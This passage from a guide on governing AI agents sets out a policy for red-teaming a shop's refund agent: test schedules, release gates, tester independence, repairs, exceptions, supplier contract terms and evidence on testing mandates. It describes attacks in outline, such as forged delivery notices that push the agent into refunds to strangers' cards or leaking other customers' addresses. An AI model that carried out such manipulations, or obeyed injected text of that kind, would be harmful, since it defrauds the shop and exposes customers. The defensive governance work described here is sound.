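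Limits outside the model make h easier to estimate. If the refund server caps the agent's refunds at $2,000 a day, an open weakness can cost at most $730,000 a year in refunds. With four new weaknesses a year, the best interval between tests is 43 days if thieves take the full amount, and longer if they take less. Lowering the cap to $500 a day would lengthen the interval to 85 days and save about $171,000 a year in tests and losses, so a lower cap may be the cheapest improvement.

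A cap on refunds doesn't limit the harm from stolen addresses, and the shop may not be able to estimate that harm in money. If it can't, it can calculate the interval from the refunds alone and then shorten it, or use the strictest published interval it can afford, as long as it records which it did. It shouldn't invent a small number to complete the formula.

### A schedule for the refund agent

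Suppose the shop has ended the pilot and launched the agent with a cap of $2,000 a day. It still expects four new weaknesses a year, and guesses that automated attacks will find two of them and that the other two need human testers. The formula gives about six days for a $200 automated test and 60 days for a $20,000 human one. Combined with the triggers and the published periods, this gives the following schedule:

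| When | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Every hour, if the service returns probabilities | The one-token check for a changed model |
| Every night, and before any change goes live | Stored attacks and honest requests, on a copy with the live settings |
| Every week | Newly generated automated attacks on the same copy |
| Every month, then every quarter once the controls are verified | Forced refunds, requests for other customers' records, and a test of the alarms |
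| Every two months | Several days of new attacks by skilled testers |
| Every 12 months | The PCI penetration test, with the refund tool added to its scope |
| After a trigger | The tests listed for that trigger, before launch if the shop planned the change |

The nightly run reuses old attacks to detect weaknesses that have returned. The weekly and two-monthly tests need new attacks, or they will only repeat the nightly run at a higher price.

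A test after a trigger can sometimes replace a scheduled one. If the shop changes its model 40 days after the last human test, and the testers then attack the whole agent, the next scheduled test can take place two months after this new test. If they attack only the new gift-card tool, the scheduled test should keep its original date. Otherwise, a team that adds a small tool every few weeks could postpone the broad test indefinitely.

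Each result should also have an expiry date, so that a missed test has a consequence. R-BED gives evidence a review date and, if needed, a later expiry date. Permission to operate can't last longer than the evidence that supports it. The shop might review its human test results after 60 days and let them expire after 90. If the testers haven't returned by then, the agent loses its refund tool and can only draft refund requests, which a colleague issues through their own account.

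A company with several critical applications may have more tests due than its testers can run. Srivastava would test the applications in the strictest tier first and keep some capacity for random checks. He would report postponed tests to the people in charge rather than move those applications to a slower tier, because moving them would make the delay look like a decision about risk.

After a year, the shop can compare its guesses with what the testers found. If the human testers found four new weaknesses instead of the expected two, the true yearly rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10. The formula then gives a testing interval of 27 to 82 days, so the shop has no strong reason to stop testing every two months. If the testers found twelve, the range would be 19 to 34 days, and the shop should test at least monthly or find out what keeps creating the weaknesses.

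## What should the written policy say?

The shop has decided what to test, which results stop a launch and how often to repeat the tests. The written policy should state these decisions so clearly that a new manager who attended none of the meetings and is eager to launch can't honestly misread them. Ten short clauses can do that. Each should name a person, an amount or a date, because a clause that only asks for "appropriate" testing lets the person most eager to launch decide how much is enough. The names and numbers here suit the refund agent, and another company would choose its own.

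### Scope

> **Clause 1. Scope.** This policy covers every application on the shop's critical list, including AI features in software the shop buys. An application missing from the inventory must not open customer records or move money.

The first sentence ties the policy to the ratings the shop has already made. The second deals with teams that avoid a rating by never reporting their application. It gives them a reason to report it, since an unreported application can't reach anything valuable. The clause doesn't mention launches or products, so a team can't avoid it by calling its agent a beta version.

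### The owner and the remaining risk

> **Clause 2 (Owner)** The head of customer service owns the refund agent, pays for its tests and repairs, and is accountable for the losses it causes. The finance director decides whether the agent may operate.

Naming one owner keeps the builders and the security staff from each assuming that the other is paying for a repair. Giving the final decision to somebody else is more controversial. Some risk remains after any test, and someone has to decide whether the shop can accept it. The obvious candidate is the person who runs the agent.

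The owner knows best what the agent is worth and what a month's delay would cost, and controls the budget for repairs. An outsider who is blamed for every theft but gets no credit for successful launches will probably reject too many of them. OMB favors the owner in M-25-21. Agencies must let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and OMB encourages them in a footnote to pick officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. Those officials must see an independent reviewer's comments when they decide, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no veto.

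Srivastava disagrees for applications that could do serious or irreversible harm. Under his rules, the approver can't be the business owner or the person in charge of the evaluation, who would be judging their own work. The best argument for this is that the owner benefits from launching on time, while a customer whose address leaks never agreed to the risk.

Who may accept a risk should therefore depend on who would bear the loss. The head of customer service could accept $900 a month in false claims if the money comes out of that department's budget. The finance director should decide on refunds to strangers' cards and leaked addresses. The finance director isn't neutral either, because the agent saves the shop wages, so the shop might also require a signature from whoever handles data protection. Nobody should be able to accept a known way of reaching a prohibited outcome, because that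 would remove the prohibition.

Signing off on a risk doesn't make the agent any safer. Srivastava's rules forbid recording the acceptance of a risk, or insurance against it, as a reduction in harm. The record must state an upper bound for the remaining risk or state that none is known.

### The release gate and the minimum test

> **Clause 3: Release gate.** The refund agent may not access the live payment system or real customer records until the testers have reported their results, those results meet the limits set before testing, and the finance director has signed an approval. The approval must state which version was tested, and it expires after 90 days.

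This clause blocks the agent's access to money and records because anyone can check whether it has that access. If the clause blocked a "launch", people could argue about what counts as one. A team might switch the agent on for a few customers without announcing it and say that the launch comes later. The 90-day period matches how long the human test results remain valid, and is also the longest authorisation that Srivastava allows in his strictest tier.

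> **Clause 4 (minimum test)** Testers must attack the whole application through every source of outside text and target every action it can take. Two skilled people must spend at least five days on new attacks, revising each attack that fails. Their report must include the techniques that did not work.

Without this clause, a team could run one automated scan overnight and truthfully say it had tested the agent. But teams may treat a minimum as the whole job, so if the testers are still finding new attacks on the fifth afternoon, they should be able to ask for more time, and the finance director should have to answer in writing.

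### Who runs the tests

> **Clause 5, independence.** Nobody who built the agent or reports to its owner may run the tests used to decide whether it operates. An outside firm must run at least every third test. The finance director hires the firm and pays the same fee whatever it finds.

Srivastava grades testers from I0 to I3 by their distance from the people who build or operate the system. The table adds what each kind of tester is likely to know, cost and want.

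| Tester | Level | Knowledge | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building team | I0 | Knows every tool and shortcut, but shares the builders' assumptions | Lowest | Wants to launch |
| A separate team under the same manager | I1 | Knows the company and can easily question the builders | Some staff time | Its manager wants to launch |
| An internal function with its own reporting line | I2 | Knows the business rules, but may lack practice at attacking AI | Permanent salaries | Works for the same company |
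| An outside firm | I3, if it has no commercial stake in the result | Has probably attacked other companies' agents, but must learn the refund rules | A fee for each test | May want the next contract |

An outside firm may not be the most independent choice. If the head of customer service hires the firm and decides whether to rehire it, the firm has a reason to write a gentle report and no longer fits Srivastava's definition of I3. The last sentence of the clause weakens that incentive.

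Srivastava also warns that independent evidence can still be wrong. An honest outside tester with two days may find less than a developer who has worried about one weakness for months. He presents it as a hypothesis for future study that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses, so his case for independence rests on incentives rather than measured results.

The shop should therefore use several kinds of tester. The builders run the stored attacks every night, because they can fix what they find the next morning. An employee outside customer service, perhaps the finance department's fraud analyst, attacks the business rules and checks the repairs. The outside firm supplies skills that the builders and the employee lack. The builders' test results can be grounds for delaying a launch but never for approving one. Testers shouldn't vote on the launch, because voting would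 put them under the same pressure as the owner.

### Repairs and repeat tests

> **Clause 6: Repairs.** If an attack causes a prohibited outcome, the owner must switch off the affected action the same day. The owner must repair other serious findings within 14 days. A finding stays open until a tester who did not make the repair has tried the attack and new variations on it without success. Only the testers may lower a finding's severity.

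Builders who rate their own findings and confirm their own repairs can close a finding by writing "fixed" next to it, or avoid the deadline by calling it minor. Srivastava likewise requires someone outside the repair team to verify the repair when the possible harm is serious. Under the clause, only one action is switched off instead of the whole agent, because people are more likely to enforce a small penalty. If that action is issuing refunds, customers can still ask the agent where their parcels are while staff handle the refunds.

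> **Clause 7. Schedule and triggers.** Testers must repeat the tests at the intervals in the annex and before any change listed there goes live. Testing a change does not postpone the next full test. Only the finance director may edit the annex.

Test intervals and triggers belong in an annex because the organization will revise them often. The last sentence prevents a team that is late for a test from lengthening the interval.

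The annex should keep to changes that a reviewer can check. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" covers an update that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. This describes the right changes, but a team often can't know whether an update has made its old tests misleading until it runs them again.

### Exceptions

Every workable policy needs a way to grant exceptions, and M-25-21 is a useful model because it combines a strict rule with several ways around it. If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, but OMB sets no deadline. Some services do need a gradual shutdown, but an agency could keep an untested system running for months while it plans one. The shop can avoid this by preparing the fallback in advance, so staff can take over refunds within a day.

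OMB also lets a Chief AI Officer waive a requirement for a particular application after assessing its risks and explaining in writing why one of two grounds applies. The first is that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall. This ground makes sense for a system that directs ambulances during a flood, for example, if testing it would require taking it offline.

The second ground is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This ground could justify so many waivers that the rule has little effect, because a team's case for a waiver gets stronger the longer it avoids testing. Once the refund agent has run for six months and the shop has let half its support staff go, for example, switching it off would seriously disrupt the business.

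Under OMB's rules, the officer can't delegate the waiver decision, must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, and must reassess a waiver if conditions change significantly. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence, and publish a summary where the law allows. These duties make a waiver embarrassing to keep, but none of them ends it, so an officer could certify the same one every year indefinitely.

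Pilots have the easiest route. They are exempt from the minimum practices if four conditions hold:

- the pilot is "of limited scale and duration"
- the Chief AI Officer certifies it and the agency tracks it centrally
- people can opt in or out, when possible
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable

OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's scale or duration. A pilot with 5% of the users of a national benefits service could involve many people, and an agency could follow one pilot with another. The exemption also lets agencies skip security testing when real people first use the system, even though an attacker can volunteer for the pilot.

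> **Clause 8. Exceptions.** Only the finance director may grant an exception, in writing, for one application and one requirement. The director must explain in it why complying now would do more harm than waiting, and identify the limit outside the model that protects customers in the meantime. An exception ends after 30 days, and only the board may renew it, and only once. No application may be under exceptions for more than 60 days a year. A pilot that has not met the full standard needs an exception, and may serve at most 200 volunteers and refund at most $500 a day. No exception may permit a prohibited outcome.

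The yearly limit applies to the whole application because a team could otherwise get a new exception for each requirement. With the yearly limit and the daily cap, a pilot under exceptions can lose at most $30,000 in refunds in a year. With only the daily cap and unlimited renewals, it could lose $182,500.

In R-BED, an exception changes what the shop permits but leaves the status of every claim as it was, because it adds no evidence. If nobody has shown that the server rejects forged refunds, that claim stays unresolved while the exception is in effect, and the finance director should see it marked as unresolved.

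### Records and lawsuits

> Clause 9 covers records. For each test, the shop keeps the version tested, the attacks, the logs, the findings, the repairs and the signed decision for five years. Nobody may edit a report after the testers deliver it. The owner must answer each finding in writing.

These records let a later tester repeat an attack and let a reviewer see who accepted which risk. The ban on editing prevents the owner from asking for a draft and negotiating a "critical" rating down to "moderate" before anyone else reads it. The testers can still add a dated correction. Five years is an example, since the right period depends partly on how long customers have to sue.

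An opponent in a lawsuit may obtain these records, so a company may want to make every test report legally privileged, which would let it refuse to hand the report over. American attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and in-house testers can't claim it by themselves. In the panel that TechTarget reports, the attorney David Patariu warned that a company can't add the privilege afterwards to tests that engineers ran on their own, because a court would suspect it of hiding documents. A company that wants the privilege therefore has to involve a lawyer before testing starts.

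Privilege also varies by country, and the panel's advice reflects American practice. In the 2010 Akzo Nobel case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. A company that sells in several countries should get local legal advice before relying on privilege in any of them.

Heavy secrecy also makes repairs harder, because builders can't repair a flaw they haven't read about, and sharing a privileged report with a supplier may end the privilege. It makes sense to write the factual test report on the assumption that a judge may read it, and to ask the lawyer for separate advice about liability. The report should state what the testers did and found, without guessing who was negligent. The shop's best protection against an unrepaired flaw is to repair it or switch off the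 affected action, which the deadlines in clause 6 already require.

### Consequences and the deployment pipeline

> **Clause 10. Consequences.** If the agent misses a test, a repair deadline or a renewal date, it loses access to payments and customer records that day, and human staff take over. It regains access only by passing the release gate. The shop disciplines people who deliberately bypass the gate. It never punishes anyone for reporting a flaw.

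Somebody has to enforce this clause, even on a busy day and against the wishes of a senior colleague. This is easier if software does it. A deployment pipeline is the series of automatic steps that takes a change from a developer's computer to the live service, and one of those steps can enforce the clause by stopping the change.

Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* describes how to require security testing before an agent enters production. The organisation decides which attacks each agent must face, how severe a weakness must be to block launch, and who reviews the results. The builders scan the agent and send the results to a security team. If the scan finds a weakness that severe, the agent can't enter production until the builders have fixed the weakness and run the scan again. Microsoft would test an agent that can use payment systems more thoroughly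 than one that answers questions from a fixed set of documents.

The guidance also promotes Microsoft's own products. Microsoft rates the effort as low because it assumes the customer has already set up its AI Red Teaming Agent, and it recommends its Foundry Control Plane for finding agents that haven't passed. The basic method works without either product, since any pipeline that can check a record can block a release. The shop would need to add a separate rule for changes to existing agents, because the requirement covers new ones. It would also need more than the scan the builders submit themselves, which is I0 evidence from an automated tool and wouldn't satisfy clauses 4 and 5.

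When the testers finish, the shop's pipeline could calculate a fingerprint of everything they attacked, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model version, instructions, tools or permissions. The finance director would sign a record with that fingerprint and an expiry date. Before each release, the pipeline would calculate the fingerprint again. If it matches and the record is current, the release would continue. If it doesn't match, the pipeline would look up the change in the annex and wait for the tests listed there and a new signature.

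An engineer can edit the live instructions through an administration page without going through the pipeline, so the refund server should have its own check. The server can give the agent a temporary key that works only with the signed fingerprint and expires when the signature does. If nobody renews the signature, refunds stop automatically, without a junior employee having to call the head of customer service.

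In an emergency, anyone on duty should be able to reduce the agent's powers immediately, because waiting for a signature could increase the losses. Any change that increases the agent's powers must still pass the full gate. Every few months, a tester should submit a version with a failed record and confirm that the pipeline rejects it.

### Terms for AI that the shop buys

The shop can't put a gate in a supplier's pipeline, so it needs to get rights written into the contract before it signs. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes what can happen otherwise. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, wanted generative AI to help draft plans for local communities. They used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then found that they couldn't require the supplier to test the system after the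 award. At another agency, the supplier of maintenance software added a chatbot that the agency hadn't requested. GAO looked closely at only 13 purchases and doesn't treat them as representative, but officials at all the agencies it selected had trouble defining requirements and contract terms for AI.

The policy can borrow wording from two federal documents. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a companion to M-25-21, sets out terms for agencies' AI contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies. GSA later revised the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the revised version before formal rulemaking, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*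 reports that it took effect on 19 October. The table uses the draft only for wording, except where it names MeriTalk.

| Term | Federal model | Wording for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | The buyer can evaluate the system regularly, with data the supplier can't see (OMB) | The shop may attack its own account, using invented customers, on two days' notice |
| Notice of changes | Within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens safeguards (GSA draft) | The supplier gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, filters or default instructions |
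| Time to test a new model | Reasonable effort to offer old and new together for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version (GSA draft) | The old version stays available for 30 days after the shop receives the new one |
| Return to the old version | Encouraged if a new version misses performance standards (OMB) | The supplier restores the old version within a day if the new one fails the shop's tests |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovery (MeriTalk) | The same, plus the logs for the shop's account |
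| Sharing results | The contract may not stop an agency from sharing them internally (OMB) | The shop may share results with its testers, payment company, insurer and regulators |

GSA's seven-day notice period starts when the supplier identifies the change, so a weaker filter may already have been live for a week or more when the buyer hears about it. The shop should ask for notice before a change goes live, with an exception for urgent security repairs. A 30-day overlap leaves time for five days of testing, two weeks of repairs and a retest, but a 15-day overlap does not.

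If the supplier insists on running the tests itself, OMB tells agencies to monitor the tests closely and to require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable. The shop should ask for the same. OMB protects only sharing inside the agency, so a supplier could still forbid a buyer to warn other customers about a flaw. The shop could negotiate the right to warn them 90 days after telling the supplier, which leaves time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it.

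Testers also need to see what the product did. According to MeriTalk, GSA's clause requires a system that works in steps to provide a summary of the steps it records, through a documented interface that other software can read. It doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. For the helpdesk software, a list of the records it opened and the messages it sent would be enough to show whether an attack worked.

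These federal rules have a gap in scope that the shop shouldn't copy. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that GSA's clause applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase, not if it is incidental to the product. OMB similarly excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The supplier of the shop's helpdesk software could say that it sells a ticketing system and that the AI merely drafts replies, but that AI reads every customer's messages. The shop's contract should apply to any AI feature that can read customer data or take an action, however small a part of the product it is.

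The company that signs the contract may not control the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that federal contractors remain responsible even then, and may depend on the model's provider to tell them about changes and incidents. If the helpdesk company promises the shop 30 days' notice but the model's developer promises the helpdesk company none, the helpdesk company can't keep its promise. The shop should ask to see the notice term in the helpdesk company's contract with the developer.

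A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a small shop. The shop has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it could follow the example of Maven, a Defense Department programme that analyses satellite and aerial images. Maven officials told GAO that they gave several suppliers fairly small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. The shop could run a month's trial with two helpdesk suppliers, using invented customers, and tell both that its choice will depend partly on whether they grant it the right to test. If neither agrees, it can still buy the ticketing system and leave the AI feature switched off.

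## Do testing mandates work?

If the shop follows its policy for a year and nobody steals a refund, the policy may have worked, or no fraudster may have tried. To judge a mandate, the shop has to check whether its teams ran the tests, whether the tests led to repairs, and whether customers and the shop lost less as a result. A mandate can achieve one of these without achieving the next. There is a fair amount of public evidence about compliance, less about repairs, and very little about harm.

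### Do organisations comply?

The best evidence on AI comes from US federal agencies, which had until 3 April 2026 to adopt M-25-21's practices, including testing before deployment. Their 2025 inventory contains 445 high-impact uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the government's file, counts 45 uses with completed testing, 82 with testing in progress and 318 with no answer. Some uses with no answer may have been tested, so the share with completed testing could be anywhere from 10%, if none of them were, to 82%, if all were.

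Many of the blanks were probably allowed. OMB required an answer only for high-impact uses in full deployment, so an agency could leave the field empty for a pilot. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 uses. FedScoop reports that in April the department published a new inventory with the compliance fields filled in for its 90 deployed uses. The consolidated file may not include those answers. If all 90 were blank before and are now listed as having completed testing, the total with that status rises from 45 to 135, or 30% of the 445 uses.

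Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, for which agencies had to provide certain information, and found that more than 85% lacked some of it. The missing information could be about an appeal process, so some of these uses may have been thoroughly tested.

FedScoop also asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. Their answers and updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
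|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had complied and had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Said it had complied; moved four uses out of deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use; another still fell short |
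| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update and did not reply |

The mandate had some effect, since the Labor Department says it stopped the uses that didn't comply. But an agency can also comply by reclassifying a tool. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several such changes in the department's July update. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a tool that identifies travellers, and erased its answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Pilots can be exempt from the testing rule. However, the department gave one airport-security tool a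 stricter rating and described its safeguards.

The Justice Department also missed the deadline. Unlike some other late agencies, it still hadn't published an update when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) came out. The department's January inventory showed that the FBI had completed none of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses. The bureau's chief AI officer says a review board handles testing for every use, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

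The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the files on five high-impact AI uses deployed at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but only one of the five uses had records of such testing. The team responsible said that, as of July, the Treasury had not sent it guidance on how to implement the memorandum, so some of the delay may come from confusion rather than evasion. The sample is small, and the audit concerned data quality, not attacks.

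The federal figures can't show how many agencies attacked their AI either, because M-25-21 also accepts tests that involve no attack.

Older mandates suggest that compliance stays difficult even when a rule has commercial penalties. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, was 15 years old when the telecoms company Verizon published its 2020 *Payment Security Report*. Verizon found that the share of organisations in full compliance at an interim check had fallen from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. Only 51.9% met the standard's requirement to test security systems and processes.

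### Does testing lead to repairs?

Skilled testers find weaknesses in nearly every AI application they attack, but it is less certain that companies will fix them. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, reported in 2025 that its customers had fixed 69% of the serious weaknesses its testers found overall, but only 21% of those in generative AI applications. The rate for AI was this low even though these customers had chosen to pay for testing. Some of the unfixed weaknesses may have been found too recently to have been repaired, and others may be in a rented model that the customer can't change.

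Banks have the longest experience of mandatory red teaming. In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which testers imitate known attackers against a bank's live systems. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's 2018 framework, works similarly, and DORA's threat-led tests use its method. These tests find real problems at large, closely supervised firms. The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST results describe recurring weaknesses, such as poor access control and slow detection of intruders.

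The summaries omit the firms' names and the share of weaknesses they fixed. If a problem appears in several years' summaries, banks might be ignoring their reports, or different banks might have taken the test each year. Regulators have a good reason for the secrecy, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help thieves, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the schemes.

The comparison between banks and AI is also weaker for fixing flaws than for finding them. If a bank deletes an unused administrator account, nobody can log in through it again, but a fix to a model may stop only the version of the attack that the testers tried. A supervisor who accepts a written repair plan from a bank should want to see a new attack fail before accepting a fix to an AI agent.

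### Does harm fall?

PCI DSS has existed long enough to have prevented many thefts, but its record is hard to interpret. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards. Defenders of the standard argue that breached companies turn out not to have been compliant. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

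That defence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators search a breached company much more thoroughly than an ordinary assessor does. Suppose a standard has 250 requirements and a careful company has a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently, on any given day. The chance that it meets all of them that day is only about 8%. If ten such companies were chosen at random, there would be a 43% chance that every one had at least one lapse, so finding a lapse at each of ten breached companies would be weak evidence that lapses cause breaches.

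Comparing tested companies with untested ones doesn't settle the matter either, because the two groups differ before any testing. A company that volunteers for testing is probably careful in other ways, which makes testing look more effective than it is. When authorities choose which banks to test, they choose large ones that attract more attacks, which makes testing look less effective than it is. If testing halved each attack's chance of success but the chosen banks faced four times as many attacks, they would still suffer twice as many successful attacks as untested banks.

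Researchers can reduce this problem when a rule takes effect in different places at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used differences in when American states began requiring companies to tell people that their data had leaked. They estimated that these laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. No comparable study of mandatory security testing for AI seems to exist, and the main AI rules are so new that there has been little to study.

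A single company can't fill this gap from its own records. Suppose it has ten critical applications, and testing cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident in each from 5% to 2.5%. The company would have a 47% chance of going three years without a serious incident, compared with 21% without testing. A clean record is only about twice as likely if the testing works, which is far too weak as evidence to tell the board that it does.

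A regulator that oversees thousands of firms could learn much more by randomly choosing which firms start testing first, then comparing their losses with those of the firms that start later. It would need to count losses the same way in both groups. The comparison could still miss some losses, because stolen card numbers eventually show up as fraudulent purchases, but an address that an AI agent gives to a stranger may never be recorded.

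### Security theatre and false assurance

Security theatre is a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and co-authors applied the term to AI in 2024, when companies already disagreed about the purpose of red teaming. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to theatre. Majumdar and colleagues have since argued more specifically that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation also tracks its findings, sets priorities, repairs the flaws and checks the repairs. They also criticise many AI companies for waiting until a system is built to test it. At the shop, testers can show that the agent sends refunds to strangers' cards, but by then nobody is asking whether an agent should be able to change the card at all.

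These arguments describe how red teaming can fail but don't measure how often it does. They apply most strongly to rules that require reporting only whether a test took place. The federal inventory form, for example, has a multiple-choice question on whether the agency tested before deployment, but no field for what the testers tried or found. The arguments are weaker against a rule that bars the agent from issuing refunds until a tester has tried and failed to repeat the attack.

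Teams may also prepare for the test instead of for real attackers. If the builders know that testers always begin with forged delivery notices, the agent will become very good at spotting those notices. The shop can detect this by comparing the agent's results on old and new attacks. If the agent resists every stored attack but falls for 15% of the new ones, the builders have prepared it for the test.

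False assurance is harder to deal with, because an honest, competent test can cause it. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $500 a day while it is unsure about the agent, then raises the limit to $2,000 after a clean test. If the test and repairs halved the chance of a successful attack but the shop could now lose four times as much in each one, its expected loss has doubled even though the test worked. The shop could avoid this by requiring separate evidence for each increase, such as proof that an alarm stops a theft before it reaches the new limit.

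### Cost, delay and hidden AI

GAO reported that officials at several US agencies named early testing, continuous evaluation and overall cost among the difficulties of buying AI. Few prices for security testing are published. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of testing an agent by attacking it, because they cover paperwork and other duties and were made before companies gave language models access to refund tools.

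The shop can estimate its own costs from its minimum human test, which takes two people five days, excluding repairs. Six such tests a year at an assumed $20,000 each, plus a $200 automated test every week, would cost about $130,000 a year. If the agent saves the shop two $50,000 salaries, testing would cost more than the agent saves. For a bank whose agent saves $10 million a year, the same tests would cost 1.3% of the savings.

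A small company in the shop's position should take away the power that makes the tests necessary, for instance by having the agent only draft refunds, rather than just skip the tests. The company can't afford the agent if the agent is worth running only with the power to pay refunds and the company can't afford to find out whether strangers can use that power.

Delay is a better objection when the application prevents harm. If a hospital's ranking tool would get urgent patients seen sooner, patients may suffer during every extra week of testing. To reduce the delay, the hospital could start the security tests while clinicians are still checking the tool's accuracy. It could also run the tool silently on real referrals before anyone acts on the rankings.

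A strict rule may also encourage teams to hide their AI. FedTech's *How Federal Agencies Can Inventory and Govern AI Systems With AI-BOMs* (2026) quotes an executive at the security company Wiz who says that developers often use AI coding tools outside their agency's oversight. Wiz sells products for finding such tools, and the executive's account doesn't compare agencies with and without a testing rule, so it can't show that mandates cause the problem. People also use unapproved software because it is convenient. Homeland Security's July inventory showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the earlier version listed it as not yet deployed. FedScoop's sources couldn't tell whether the omission was intentional.

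Teams have little reason to avoid the official route if it takes only two days, so the shop can lower the temptation by testing quickly and offering a simple route for low-risk tools. It should also compare its inventory with the AI services that appear in its network records and on company credit cards.

### Incentives instead of a rule

Critics of mandates can point out that people test more thoroughly when they want to find the flaws. A manager whose own budget covers every stolen refund will want testers who find the flaw, whereas one who only needs a certificate will want testers who finish quickly. Incentives also let companies choose how to reduce their losses. A company can cap refunds if that would lose it less money than hiring testers, and a reward for outside researchers costs little when they find nothing.

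Breach disclosure laws offer some evidence for this approach. They don't tell companies how to secure their data, but they have measurably reduced harm, which has not been shown for mandatory AI testing. The reduction is modest, and some of it may come from victims cancelling their cards after a warning rather than from companies improving their security.

The incentive to test is weak when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a shop could buy a $20,000 test that would prevent $60,000 of harm, four-fifths of it to customers. The shop itself would save only $12,000, so a manager who looked only at its accounts would refuse to pay. The test would have to prevent more than $100,000 of harm to save the shop more than it cost. Compensation claims can shift some of the loss back to the shop, but a customer whose address leaked may never learn how it happened.

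The shop can rely on incentives to limit false claims about faulty goods, because it pays for those itself, but it needs a rule to guard against leaked addresses and refunds to strangers' cards. It can also use both, by requiring the release test and separately rewarding outside researchers for finding anything the test missed.

### Measuring the shop's own mandate

A year without thefts is weak evidence that the mandate works, so the shop has to judge it by things it can observe more often. Most of the obvious measures are easy to game.

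| Measure | Easy way to game it | Version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Critical applications tested on time | Relabel the untested ones or call them pilots | Fix the list in January, and count removed applications as untested until an outsider confirms the reason |
| Number of weaknesses found | Report one weakness ten times, or stop looking | Count distinct weaknesses and compare two teams' lists |
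| Attack success rate | Reuse old attacks or hire weak testers | Report stored and new attacks separately |
| Time to repair | Mark findings as fixed or minor | Stop the clock only when a tester can't repeat the attack |
| Planted flaws found | Tell the testers where they are | Have an outsider plant them and keep the list sealed |
| Serious weaknesses first found in live use | Stop investigating complaints | Include customers' reports, disputed payments and researchers' findings |

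The compliance rate deserves the most suspicion because a manager can raise it without running a test. If a company has tested six of its ten critical applications, its rate is 60%. If it relabels three of the untested ones as non-critical, the rate rises to six out of seven, or 86%. Waivers can also raise the rate. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that, since September, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the prohibitions. An application with a waiver should count as untested.

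Comparing two teams' lists can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found about half of all the weaknesses, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so around four remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones, but it is more informative than the 16 alone. If the teams had shared only two weaknesses, the estimated total would be 60, with about 40 still to be found.

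Planting flaws is a more direct way to test the testers. An outsider might weaken a copy of the agent in ten ways, for instance by removing the check on new cards, and see how many the team reports. If the team finds eight, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, so the shop should combine results from several rounds before it compares two firms. It should also choose flaws like those real attackers exploit, since a team that finds ten obvious flaws may still miss a subtle one.

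The last measure in the table is the most closely tied to actual harm. Each time a customer, researcher or thief reveals a serious weakness, someone outside the testing team should check whether it existed at the last test and whether the testers could have reached it. A few misses are normal. If half of the year's serious weaknesses were found this way, testing more often with the same people would probably waste money, and the shop should change the testers or the attacks they try.
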